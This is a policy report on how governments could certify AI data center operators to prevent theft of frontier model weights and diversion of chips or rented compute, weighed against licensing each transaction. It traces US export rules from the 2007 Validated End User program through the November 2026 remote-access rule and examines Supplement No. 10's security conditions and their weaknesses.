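# Certifying trusted data centers to protect frontier model weights and compute

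## What a trusted-operator certificate is and what it is meant to protect

Trusted-operator certification is a status that a government gives to a data center operator that meets a security standard and accepts checks. In return, the government loosens its controls on the operator, usually by letting it buy advanced AI chips without a separate permission for each order. The United States added such a scheme to its export regulations in October 2024 but had not listed any data centers under it by May 2026. In December 2026, a senior US official said that Washington wanted Singapore to shape a standard for "trusted AI data centres".

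Supporters want such a certificate to prevent the theft of model weights and the diversion of chips or computing power to people barred from having them.

### Weights, compute and how each goes astray

A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit agency, describes them as parameters that make the results of some operations inside the model count for more than others. Training a frontier model is very expensive, and almost everything the money buys ends up in the weights, so anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for the training. They are also easy to carry, since a trillion weights stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

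A data center stores a model's weights as files on storage servers. When the model is answering users, the chips running it also hold copies in memory. A busy service runs many copies at once, often in several buildings. Every copy is a target for theft and has administrators who can access it.

Compute is the computing power of the AI chips. The chips sit in servers, which are mounted in racks, and fast cables join the racks so that thousands of chips can work on one job. The operator may use this power for its own models or rent it out to customers over the internet.

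In this report, theft means the unauthorized copying of weights. The original stays in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing, and the owner cannot get the copy back. The thief may be a network intruder or an employee with a login.

An approved buyer can divert chips by taking delivery of them and passing them on to a barred buyer. An inspector can catch this by checking the chips in the building against a list of serial numbers. The operator can also divert computing power without moving the chips, by renting time on them to a barred company, perhaps through a reseller or a shell company. Counting chips can't detect this, and any evidence would be in customer records and usage logs.

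For years US law treated the two kinds of diversion differently. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, concluded in 2009 that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in a third country, generally without breaking any export rule. BIS closed much of that gap in November 2026, which broadened what counts as diversion. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency said it wanted to stop buyers from getting around the limits on chips "through remote computing arrangements".

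The operator is a victim in most thefts, but in many diversions it is responsible or at least ignores what is happening. A certificate meant to prevent both therefore has to cover the operator's honesty as well as its competence. Neither is good evidence of the other, since an honest company can have weak network security and a company with excellent security can still sell to buyers it shouldn't.

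### The five parts of a scheme

Any certification scheme has five parts:

- a standard, which sets out what the company must do;
- an assessor, who checks whether the company does it;
- an authority, which grants the status;
- a benefit, which gives companies a reason to apply;
- a way to withdraw the status from a company that no longer deserves it.

Customs agencies have run schemes like this for decades. In the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT), which began in 2001, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) publishes security criteria for companies that move goods into the country. After its own specialists visit a company, CBP admits it as a member and inspects its cargo less often. CBP can suspend or expel a member that no longer meets the criteria.

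The closest thing in export control to a trusted-operator certificate is Validated End User (VEU) status, which lets a foreign company receive listed goods without a license for each shipment. A committee drawn from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decides who gets it. The committee must vote unanimously to admit a company but can remove one by majority vote, according to BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748—End-User Review Committee Procedures*.

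The standard for approval is much looser than the voting rule. *Part 748* of the BIS regulations lists several factors for the committee to consider: the company's record of using goods for proper purposes, its compliance with US export controls, its plan for controlling technology, its ability to guard against "misuse and diversion of computing resources", its ties to other companies, and its agreement to on-site reviews by US officials. The committee has to use judgment because none of these factors has a set threshold. The program has no independent assessor. The government reads the application, makes the visits and grants the status, as CBP does in customs.

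### The US rules from 2007 to 2026

BIS created VEU status in 2007, and the oldest approvals still on its list date from October of that year. The program was open to companies in China and India and had nothing to do with AI. Each entry on the list names a company, the goods it may receive and the street addresses where it may receive them. For example, Boeing's composites plant in Tianjin may import certain machine tools that are accurate to no better than 13 microns.

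In October 2022, BIS began requiring licenses to export advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it extended the requirement to a wider group of countries. Data center operators in those countries then needed licenses too, even if the US government had no objection to them. To address this, BIS added the Data Center VEU to the program, effective October 2, 2024. An operator would meet the requirements "up front", as BIS put it in *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), and US exporters could then ship to it under one general authorization.

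The Federal Register rule *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) required an operator applying for authorization to list its current and potential customers and disclose any dealings with organizations on US sanctions and export blacklists. The operator also had to describe its physical security, network, logging and monitoring, staff vetting and incident response plan, and explain how much compute each intended use required. Its national government had to give the US government assurances about the safe use of the technology. Once approved, the operator had to report twice a year on its chip inventory, its customers and its use of the compute. China and other countries under US arms embargoes could not host such a data center.

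One condition BIS said it might attach to an approval was a promise not to supply computing power above set thresholds to "entities or countries of concern". In 2024 the general rules still did not restrict most cloud rental, so a certified operator that made this promise would have accepted a limit that its uncertified competitors did not face. One attraction of certification is that a government can attach conditions to it that it has not yet managed to impose on everyone.

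Three months later, in January 2025, BIS folded the new program into the much broader AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and, for the first time, put an export control on model weights. The rule also split the Data Center VEU in two (Akin Gump, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*). Universal status let operators headquartered in a short list of favored countries build almost anywhere. National status was open to operators from many more countries. Both required operators to meet new security and reporting conditions in Supplement No. 10, with the baseline security duties due to begin on January 15, 2026 (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025).

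In practice, they never began. On May 13, 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury, the Commerce Department under the new administration announced that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. BIS said it would not enforce the new requirements in the meantime, but Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* points out that this left the regulation itself in place. BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748—Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* was still in the regulations in late August 2026, fifteen months after the announcement. During that period, an operator that wanted the certificate could read what the standard required but could not know whether meeting it would bring any benefit.

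Meanwhile, BIS cut back the older program. In August 2025, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) withdrew validated end-user status from Samsung and SK hynix chip factories in China, effective at the end of that year. The agency called the program a "loophole" for a "select group of foreign semiconductor manufacturers", as Export Compliance Daily reported in *BIS Says VEU Program Is Loophole, Plans to Delist Samsung, SK Hynix* (2025).

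BIS formally ended the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS noted that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". But the interim rule tightened controls on individual transactions, adding license requirements for chips bound for five countries, including Singapore, and for data centers anywhere that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

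### What is left of the Data Center VEU

It is unclear whether the October 2024 program survived the rescission. BIS did not name it in the new rule's summary or list of main changes. The rule amends Part 748, which contains the program, but this is weak evidence that the program ended, because Part 748 also contained AI model classification instructions, which became unnecessary once the control on weights was gone.

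The VEU section probably survives in its 2024 form. BIS wrote the current section in October 2024, and the Diffusion Rule amended it in January 2025. Removing those amendments should leave the October version, without the split into Universal and National status and without Supplement No. 10. But the earlier text may not have been fully restored, because BIS removed only "most of" the Diffusion Rule and kept at least one of its license exceptions, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An operator would be wise to get BIS to confirm the section's status before spending money on an application.

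BIS said in 2024 that it would list each authorized data center by name and location in the regulations, and that a center could begin receiving goods only after it was listed. On May 17, 2026, more than nineteen months after applications opened, the official list in Part 748 held five companies: the Chinese operations of AMD, Applied Materials, Boeing and Lam Research, and one General Electric business in India. All five had the older, general kind of status. Unless BIS has approved a data center since then, no operator has ever held the certificate, so certified operators can't be compared with uncertified ones. Evidence about how such a scheme would perform has to come from neighboring fields, such as customs and auditing.

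### A certificate for weights without a control on weights

The November 2026 rule also removed ECCN 4E091, the export control classification number for model weights. An ECCN determines which license rules apply to a product. This one covered the unpublished weights of the most capable models. Its lower limit changed as open models improved, because a model was exempt if its training had used less computation than it would take to match the best openly published model.

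When the government removed category 4E091, it lost leverage over data center operators. Under 4E091, a developer would have needed a license or an exemption to place frontier weights in a foreign data center, and BIS could have made certification of the data center a condition for either. Now there is no license requirement for weights that a certificate could waive, and the government cannot take away an operator's permission to hold weights by revoking its certificate. The removal did little to help thieves, who do not apply for licenses, and laws against hacking and trade secret theft still apply.

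BIS can still regulate weights indirectly, by making their protection a condition of easy access to chips. This leverage weakens once an operator has the chips it wants, and it does not apply to operators that need no export license, including any company buying chips for use inside the United States. US companies are also exempt from the new license requirement in the five named countries if the exporter files reports. The operators most likely to hold the weights of American frontier models therefore probably have the least to gain from a certificate that makes chips easier to get.

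### Singapore, and the question to be answered

Certification was under discussion again less than two weeks after the new rule took effect. On December 1, 2026, Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, told reporters, "We want Singapore to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres", and said "trustworthy entities" would keep getting American technology, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). Singapore's ministries had already said they were exploring with Washington how to arrange "trusted access" for local companies. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong had offered to facilitate US checks on how companies were using the chips, but insisted that it was not Singapore's role to enforce other countries' export controls.

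Of the five parts, the standard had yet to be written and the benefit had been stated in general terms. Wong's offer suggests that US officials might do some of the assessing. Neither government had said who would grant the status or who could take it away. Withdrawal is delicate given Wong's reservation, because taking away a Singaporean company's status for breaking a US rule would look very much like enforcing that rule.

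Administrators of a certification scheme can always count the applications they read, the sites they visit and the certificates they issue, but these counts don't measure how much harm the scheme prevents. A fall in reported thefts could mean that operators had become more secure, or that thieves had become harder to notice. Diverted chips leave gaps in an inventory, but rented compute leaves none. Governments could also put the same money and staff into licensing each transaction or verifying the hardware itself. They therefore need to ask whether certification would make theft and diversion rarer than those alternatives would, and how anyone would know, which is at least as hard to answer.

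## The case for certifying operators

Supporters of certification argue that no government has enough inspectors to examine every data center that wants advanced chips. They propose that officials examine large operators thoroughly, give those that pass easier access to chips, and spend the time saved on buyers they know little about. For this to work, one careful review must replace many smaller ones, and operators must value easier access to chips enough to pay for better security. Certification must also give officials inspection rights that a sale does not, and the operators must be few enough for officials to examine each one closely.

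### One review in place of many

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened its Validated End-User (VEU) program to data centers in 2024, it emphasized that companies would no longer need "multiple individual export licenses".

Certification would also save officials time. Under BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, a license for advanced chips was generally valid for one year. Exporters had to apply separately for each country that had a chip quota and attach a purchase order for the actual quantity. An operator that bought chips every year for three years in three such countries would have needed at least nine licenses. Officials would have reviewed the same company nine times, although its owners, main customers and physical security had probably changed little between reviews.

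BIS based its argument on risk, not staffing. It wanted to "scrutinize any transaction that presents an elevated risk of diversion or misuse" and ease the burden on everyone else. But sorting buyers by risk is only worthwhile if reviewers' time is limited, since otherwise they could scrutinize every buyer.

A single review goes out of date as operators get new owners and take on new customers. The 2024 Federal Register rule dealt with this by treating everything in an application as a continuing statement of fact, so an operator had to report any material change promptly, even while BIS was still considering its application. But if an operator doesn't report a change, officials will learn of it only from a visit or a tip.

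Applying carried little legal risk because an operator that BIS turned down faced no new license requirement and could still get chips under ordinary licenses. A program that punished failed applicants would attract only companies that were already sure of passing, and their security needs the least improvement.

### Security as the price of chips

US law does not require most of the protection that frontier weights need. Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, the country had no "single comprehensive regulatory framework governing data centers", only a growing collection of rules on investment, data, exports and supply chains. Operators have commercial reasons to protect their customers' property, but if a foreign military obtains stolen weights, most of the harm falls on people who have no contract with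 the operator. Operators will therefore tend to buy less security than the public needs.

Certification is meant to close this gap by giving operators easier access to chips in return for better security. Thea Rozman Kendler, then the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export administration, said in 2024 that data centers showing "commitment to the highest security standards" would get easier access to US technology. In January 2025, BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) extended the offer to countries as well as companies, if they were "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations". New America's *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends more generally that governments focus on giving operators incentives to adopt good security practices.

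The Diffusion Rule quantified the reward for certification. BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), a score based on how many operations a chip performs per second and at what numerical precision. The White House expressed two of the rule's limits as numbers of advanced chips, about 1,700 and 320,000 according to TechRepublic's *US Chip Export Rule Proposes Limits to Thwart Chinese GPUs*. Both figures imply a TPP of roughly 15,800 per chip, which can be used to convert the rule's other limits into chip counts.

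| Who could receive the chips | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer in one year, without a license | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| All licensed buyers in a typical country together, through 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same buyers, if their government gave security assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One operator with National status in one country, by 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

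A single certified operator could therefore have installed 320,000 chips in a country, more than six times the 50,000 allowed for all the licensed buyers there put together. BIS said the low country limits would "encourage such entities to meet the conditions" for certification. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, the difference is about $8 billion of hardware. Guards, background checks and annual assessments are probably a small expense for a business of that size.

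Certification rewards operators by waiving a license requirement, so the reward is only as large as the burden of that requirement. This also means certification can't replace licensing entirely. Under the 2024 rule, conditions attached to particular goods lapsed once those goods either no longer needed a license or qualified for an exception. A government that relaxes its chip controls therefore also releases certified operators from some of their promises.

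Timing also matters, because a buyer who already has a promise of chips has less reason to accept expensive conditions. Egan (2025) argues in *Global Compute and National Security*, a Center for a New American Security report, that strict limits push friendly countries toward other suppliers, and that the United States should sell them computing power with safeguards attached. Egan supports building secure data centers with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The agreement with the Emirates provided for 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, but in July 2025, two months after its announcement, the two sides were still working out the security measures.

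### Rights that come with the status

In an ordinary sale, the buyer signs a statement about who will use the goods and for what, but such statements have limited value. The law firm Morgan Lewis warns companies in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) that boilerplate clauses and self-certifications cannot by themselves outweigh other signs of a violation. US officials also have no general power to enter a building in another country, so they need the operator's consent, and usually its government's.

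An operator with Data Center VEU status would have given that consent in advance. Its twice-yearly reports would also have shown when each delivery of chips arrived and who received it. Companies re-exporting chips to the operator had to file their own reports of quantities and values, so officials could compare the two sets of figures without travelling.

Another condition made violations easier to prove. A certified operator could use its chips only at its own facilities in authorized locations, and could move them within the country only to another of its authorized sites. If an inspector found that a rack of working chips had gone elsewhere, BIS could prove a breach without showing that the chips had reached China.

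A license can carry similar terms, but they apply only to the goods it covers. Certification covers the operator itself, including its customer list and security staff, even when no order is pending.

To be certified, operators must give up some confidentiality. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai discusses a BIS proposal, which it considers probably modeled on VEU status, to require prior approval for projects with more than 1,000 chips. It calls the review a "largely one-way transparency requirement" because the applicant would have to disclose sensitive commercial information such as the data center's exact purpose. Supporters of certification would agree that it is one-way and say that operators disclose this information in exchange for access to the chips. The objection is stronger for a cloud company whose customers do not want a foreign government to have their names. The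 2024 rule excused an applicant from listing its customers if a law prohibited it or in similarly exceptional circumstances, so the government may lack the information most useful for catching diversion through rented compute.

### How few operators there are

In its paperwork estimate for the 2024 rule, BIS expected ten applications. That is only a rough guide, but a four-department committee could study ten companies in depth. The Diffusion Rule also kept small buyers out of the system by exempting orders below 1,700 chips. BIS reasoned that training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, so officials could leave most universities and hospitals alone and concentrate on large clusters. Egan argues that computing power is easier to control than algorithms or know-how because it is physical and comes from a narrow supply chain.

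Some proposals would shrink the group further. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Congress that allies could buy AI chips if an approved American company operated the data center. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that the government's AI export program prioritize US-operated cloud services in countries that are not close allies, partly because it considers them more secure than sales of hardware alone. Officials would then deal mostly with companies they already know and can reach under US law.

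But even a small number of operators can run many data centers. Under the Diffusion Rule, an operator with Universal status could add a data center in a new location by notifying BIS 180 days before the first shipment. BIS also acknowledged that, at a single site, different companies might own the building, guard it, own the chips and run the software. It required the owner of the chips to apply, required any separate company operating them to hold its own status, and said it might ask the others for written assurances. A thief needs only one weak building or one careless contractor, and officials could not examine the places that hold weights and chips as closely as the small number of operators suggests.

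### The conditions in Supplement No. 10

Supplement No. 10 is the most detailed design yet for certifying AI data centers. Its 19 paragraphs cover who owns the operator, how it protects its buildings and networks, whom it employs and where it may put its chips. They applied, with a few differences, to operators with either Universal or National status.

**Ownership and foreign ties.** BIS required an operator to have no ties to the militaries or military intelligence services covered by its export rules, including through joint research. The ban extended to parent companies, subsidiaries and staff acting in their professional roles. The operator had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from companies based in Macau or in countries under US arms embargoes, including China. It also had to report investments and loans from those places, except for very small stakes in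 some publicly traded operators. To judge foreign influence over the operator, reviewers would have started from the manual that governs US defense contractors with access to classified information.

Under the opening paragraph, an operator could qualify with either a "demonstrated track record" of meeting security standards and export laws or a "credible plan" to do so. Requiring a track record would have excluded new operators in countries that are only starting to build large data centers, but a plan gives reviewers much less information.

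**Buildings and networks.** Each data center had to meet the requirements of FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline that the US government uses for unclassified cloud services. FedRAMP draws on SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. BIS added nine controls from the same catalog, including round-the-clock guards at the entrances, a security operations center, and tests in which people try to get into the building. Each year, an accredited third-party assessor that had already certified a cloud provider at the High level had to attest to compliance. Two separate difficulties are who would pay the assessor and whether FedRAMP High could keep out a capable state. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* looks for assumptions behind SP 800-53 and similar standards that do not hold in AI data centers.

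BIS then added its own physical rules. Core server areas could not have windows. The operator needed either roving patrols at all hours or a perimeter alarm system, with a 15-minute response time. Parts of the Defense Department's construction criteria for rooms holding highly classified information also applied. The operator also needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, and hardware and software to detect and defeat tampering.

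The operator had to keep controlled model weights on devices that no other organization used, and to log how people used its systems. It also had to limit how fast data could leave through any interface that gave access to the weights.

The rule on location was stricter than the name "trusted operator" suggests. Controlled weights could go to facilities in the United States and 18 allied countries. In other countries, a company headquartered in one of those 19 had to own or operate the facility, and embargoed countries were excluded. BIS could therefore grant National status to a company based in the Emirates, for example, and let it install hundreds of thousands of chips, but the company could not keep controlled frontier weights in an Emirati data center that it both owned and ran.

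The operator had to account for its chips at each facility every February and August, including any it had lost, scrapped, moved or resold. When shipping chips, it had to use vetted carriers, record who held the chips at each stage, take inventory on arrival, and report any theft or tampering within 30 days. It also had to dispose of old chips in a way that others could verify.

Operators with Universal status could put no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. US companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. For operators with National status, BIS set a limit for each quarter, intended to keep a company's clusters in any one country about 12 months behind what the most advanced models would need. Unlike good security, these caps limit how much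 computing power is at risk if BIS has misjudged an operator.

**Staff.** The operator had to check anyone with unescorted access against US sanctions lists. It had to exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country, or for companies on certain US blacklists. Former employees of other companies based in those countries needed further vetting. The operator also had to run an insider-threat program to spot employees who might steal or help others steal.

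BIS could revoke an operator's status in one country or worldwide, deny the operator chips or licenses, and impose other legal penalties. National status also depended on an arrangement between the two governments, and BIS could revoke that status if either government withdrew, even if the operator had done nothing wrong.

### The limit on output rates

The limit on output rates is Supplement No. 10's most direct protection against theft of weights over a network. It covers every interface through which someone could reach the weights "directly or indirectly", such as an administrator's login, a backup system or the service that answers users' questions.

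The operator works out how fast each interface needs to send data to do its job, then monitors the interface and blocks anything faster. If the weights could still get out within six months at the permitted speed, the interface may offer only a "narrow, well-defined API" (application programming interface), which is a fixed set of requests that one program can make to another, such as sending a prompt and receiving an answer. The operator has to review this interface thoroughly and secure it against attempts to extract the model.

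For a model whose weights take up one terabyte, the dividing line works out as follows:

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ (182.5 days × 86,400 seconds per day) ≈ 63,400 bytes per second

That is about 63 kilobytes, or half a megabit, per second. A home connection of 100 megabits per second would carry the whole file in about 22 hours, and a 100-gigabit data center link would take 80 seconds. The threshold scales with the size of the model, so for half a terabyte of weights it is about 32 kilobytes per second.

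An interface may run faster than this if its function is narrow enough. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At about four bytes each, 63 kilobytes per second is some 16,000 tokens per second, and a popular chatbot would need far more. Its interface may exceed the limit if it only takes in prompts and returns answers. The operator may not keep a fast, general-purpose route out, such as a login that lets an administrator copy any file at full network speed.

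Capping outbound bandwidth protects well against an intruder or employee who has access to the weights and tries to send them out over the network. Copying a terabyte of weights through a text console capped at 50 kilobytes per second would take about 230 days of continuous transfer. Defenders would have months to notice, and by the time the transfer finished, the stolen model might be well behind the newest ones.

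The protection has several holes:

- The six-month test applies to each interface separately. A thief using ten interfaces at 60 kilobytes per second each would have the full terabyte in 19 days.
- Engineers can often shrink a model's weights with some loss of quality. A copy a quarter of the size takes a quarter of the time, and BIS did not specify whether operators should run the calculation on the full or the compressed version.
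- BIS did not require operators to run the limiter on separate equipment. An intruder who takes control of the machine enforcing the cap can remove it.
- Someone who walks out with a storage drive does not use the network at all. Against that, the operator has to rely on guards, searches and staff vetting.

The limit also does little against distillation, which Egan describes as using one model's outputs to train a comparable model with a fraction of the compute. A billion tokens of answers is about four gigabytes, which would take under 18 hours to send at 63 kilobytes per second. Distillation does not copy the weights, so it is not theft in the sense used here, but the owner may lose much of the same advantage. The limit does not prevent diversion either, because a barred customer with an ordinary account can use the model all day without coming near it.

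BIS applied the limit only to weights in category 4E091. It removed that category when it formally ended the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, so anyone reviving the limit would first have to decide which models it covers.

### What an outsider can check

Some conditions in Supplement No. 10 describe facts an inspector can observe or measure. Others require the operator to follow a procedure, and a few concern outcomes, which governments care about most. The table sorts the main conditions and adds weight theft, which they are meant to prevent.

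| Condition or aim | Kind | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Fact | Match serial numbers against delivery records |
| Guards, alarms, no windows | Fact | Visit, preferably without warning |
| Dedicated devices for weights | Fact | Examine the storage system with an administrator's access |
| Caps on output rates | Fact | Try to send data faster than the cap allows |
| Limits on chips by country | Fact | Add up the chips of the whole corporate group |
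| Staff vetting and insider-threat program | Procedure | Read the plans and sample the personnel files |
| Shipping and disposal | Procedure | Trace a sample of chips from factory to scrap |
| No use by barred militaries | Outcome | Study customer records and logs for signs of it |
| No theft of weights | Outcome | Look for traces of an intrusion, which may not exist |

An assessor can verify facts about a site only as of the day of the visit. An operator can move weights onto a shared server or raise an output cap in minutes, and an assessor who visits once a year would probably miss the change. Chip counts are more likely to stay accurate, because moving thousands of servers out of a building and back is slow and conspicuous.

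Procedures are easier to fake, or to follow without much effect. For example, BIS required the operator to "develop a plan to implement a personnel vetting model". An assessor can confirm that the plan exists and that staff files are complete, but a well-prepared spy's file would also be complete.

The conditions that are easiest to verify therefore mostly protect the chips. The conditions meant to prevent weight theft depend more on procedures and on settings that can be changed quickly, and the ban on serving barred users depends on knowing who the customers really are. The reporting duties also focus more on chips. The supplement sets a 30-day deadline for reporting chips stolen in transit but none of its own for reporting stolen weights, although the general security standards it cites cover incident reporting.

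The third-party assessor's annual attestation covered only the controls from the SP 800-53 catalog. BIS made the operator responsible for the AI-specific rules, including the limit on output rates, and did not require an independent assessor to test them. BIS could audit them, but that would have used up the scarce officials' time that certification was supposed to save. A future scheme could fix this cheaply by having the assessor try to copy a large dummy file out through each interface.

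BIS never enforced Supplement No. 10, so no operator passed or failed it. It is useful as an example of how to design a certification scheme, but it provides no evidence of how well one works. By February 2026, according to Morgan Lewis, the administration was imposing many of the same security and customer-screening requirements country by country and case by case. It promised "rigorous security and reporting requirements" for chip licenses in the Middle East. For certain chips going to China, BIS made approval conditional on recipients screening their customers to prevent barred parties from using the chips remotely. In both cases, the government attached the conditions to licenses without certifying anyone.

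## The case for licensing each transaction

The conditions on those Middle Eastern and Chinese sales came out of ordinary licensing, in which officials examine a proposed sale and decide whether to allow it. Supporters of licensing can point out that a company that needs a license for every order gets no chips until an official approves them, while a certified operator keeps receiving chips until an official steps in. When the government is slow or unsure, licensing therefore tends to delay honest buyers, but certification tends to let dishonest ones keep getting chips.

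### What officials can do with discretion

Suppose an informant tells a US intelligence agency that a data center company's new investor is a front for a foreign military. To revoke the company's certificate, officials would have to act openly against an operator that had passed their checks, and explaining why could expose the informant. A licensing officer can refuse a license application, or delay it by asking for more documents, without giving the real reason. The committee that grants Validated End User status has some of this freedom because its criteria have no fixed thresholds, but it uses it mainly when a company first applies, while a licensing officer can use it on every order.

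Officials can also change the terms of licensing quickly. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued its November 2026 rule without prior notice or public comment, citing the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The rule took effect three days after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the text. An operator that had spent millions meeting a published standard would expect longer notice of a change. But the power to act quickly helps little if officials don't use it, and BIS left a gap open for 17 years after concluding in 2009 that its regulations did not cover cloud computing.

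A government with wide discretion over licenses can respond to new threats, but it can also loosen the terms if it decides that trade matters more. In January 2026, BIS (2026) stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, and began reviewing applications case by case. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters had to certify that enough chips remained for US buyers, have the chips tested by a third party in the United States, and put safeguards on customers and remote access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* objects that the policy is ambiguous and hard to enforce, and that it gives China high-end chips it would not otherwise have.

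The third argument is that certification gives adversaries more reason to infiltrate an operator. A foreign intelligence service could buy into a certified operator through a shell company, or get an agent hired there, and benefit from every later delivery. A license covers only the goods named in it, so an infiltrated buyer would have to pass another review to get the next batch. This protection is weaker when batches are large. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for two companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and an adversary that gained control of that many chips might not need another order.

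### The rule of November 19, 2026

The new rule contains two separate license requirements, one based on who will use the computing power and the other on where the chips are going.

The user-based requirement applies worldwide. An exporter needs a license if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center supplying significant compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places, so renting through a Malaysian subsidiary doesn't avoid it. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't protect itself by failing to ask. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects exporters and data centers to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, which includes tracing direct and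 indirect ownership from the company on the contract, through any holding companies, to whoever controls the group.

The duty to get a license continues after delivery. An operator that buys chips to serve local customers needs a license if it later starts renting a large block of them to a Chinese company. According to Morrison Foerster, this holds even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the original sale. The requirement also applies to chips built into a foreign-made server.

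BIS set the threshold for significant compute at a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800 (989 × 16). The AI Diffusion Rule's limits are based on the same per-chip figure.

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Servers usually hold eight chips, so that is 95 servers. BIS has said that training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, so the threshold leaves some margin below that scale. As chips improve, fewer are needed to reach the threshold. About 570 chips would reach it if each had a TPP of 21,000.

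To stop operators from splitting a large customer's compute across several buildings, BIS adds up the compute in "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share work and copy data as one system. A Chinese company could probably still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators without any of them needing a license. Connecting the sites to train one large model might well make them "linked", but the company could run a separate copy of a finished model at each site.

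BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The chips that run these systems can also train a language model, so an operator relying on this exemption has to know what its customer is running.

Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for an operator planning to expand, but less so for one that already has the chips it needs.

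The second requirement, based on destination, covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from it if the exporter reports the shipments. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS also threatened import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system for countries that tolerate evasion.

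The table applies both requirements to some invented operators, assuming the exporter knows who the customers will be.

| Operator and location | Main customer | License because of the country? | License because of the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singaporean company in Singapore | Local banks | Yes | No |
| US company in Singapore | Local banks | No, with reports | No |
| US company in Singapore | Chinese AI lab renting 2,000 H100s | No, with reports | Yes |
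| Norwegian company in Norway | Chinese AI lab renting 2,000 H100s | No | Yes |
| Norwegian company in Norway | Chinese AI lab renting 500 H100s | No | No |
| Norwegian company in Norway | Chinese online shop using 2,000 H100s for recommendations | No | No |

### Trust by nationality

The exemption for American companies is itself a trusted status because it gives a class of operators easier access to chips in return for accepting a condition, as certification would. To qualify, a company needs an American headquarters and an exporter that files reports. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The company doesn't have to pass a security audit.

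Before BIS issued the rule, the Institute for Progress (IFP) made the best case for favoring American operators. IFP argues that in countries that are not close allies, a US-operated cloud service keeps the hardware under American control. The provider can verify its customers, keep records of how they use the computing power, and cut them off. An American company that sells the chips outright can no longer monitor or control them after delivery. American operators remain subject to the worldwide requirement, so the exemption does not let them rent large clusters to Chinese labs without a license.

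The exemption also saves licensing officers a great deal of work. By IFP's count, American companies directly operated more than a quarter of the AI data centers built outside the United States as of 2025, and officers do not have to review the ones in the five countries.

But the location of a company's headquarters is a poor guide to how well it protects a data center in Johor or São Paulo. An American operator with careless administrators can get chips without the license that a Singaporean competitor with excellent security would need. This is a serious gap in protection against weight theft, because the reports concern chip shipments and BIS removed its control on weights in the same rule. IFP itself does not consider nationality sufficient for every deal, and it recommends baseline measures, including cybersecurity requirements and customer verification, for government-backed exports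 that give foreign countries direct access to large amounts of compute.

The exemption also weakens the argument that, under licensing, an adversary has no trusted status to acquire. According to BIS's summary, a company appears to qualify if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Older rules still apply to a company with a Chinese parent, but they can be enforced only if someone discovers who the parent is. A front company with a convincing American head office would have much the same advantage as a certified company, without having been inspected.

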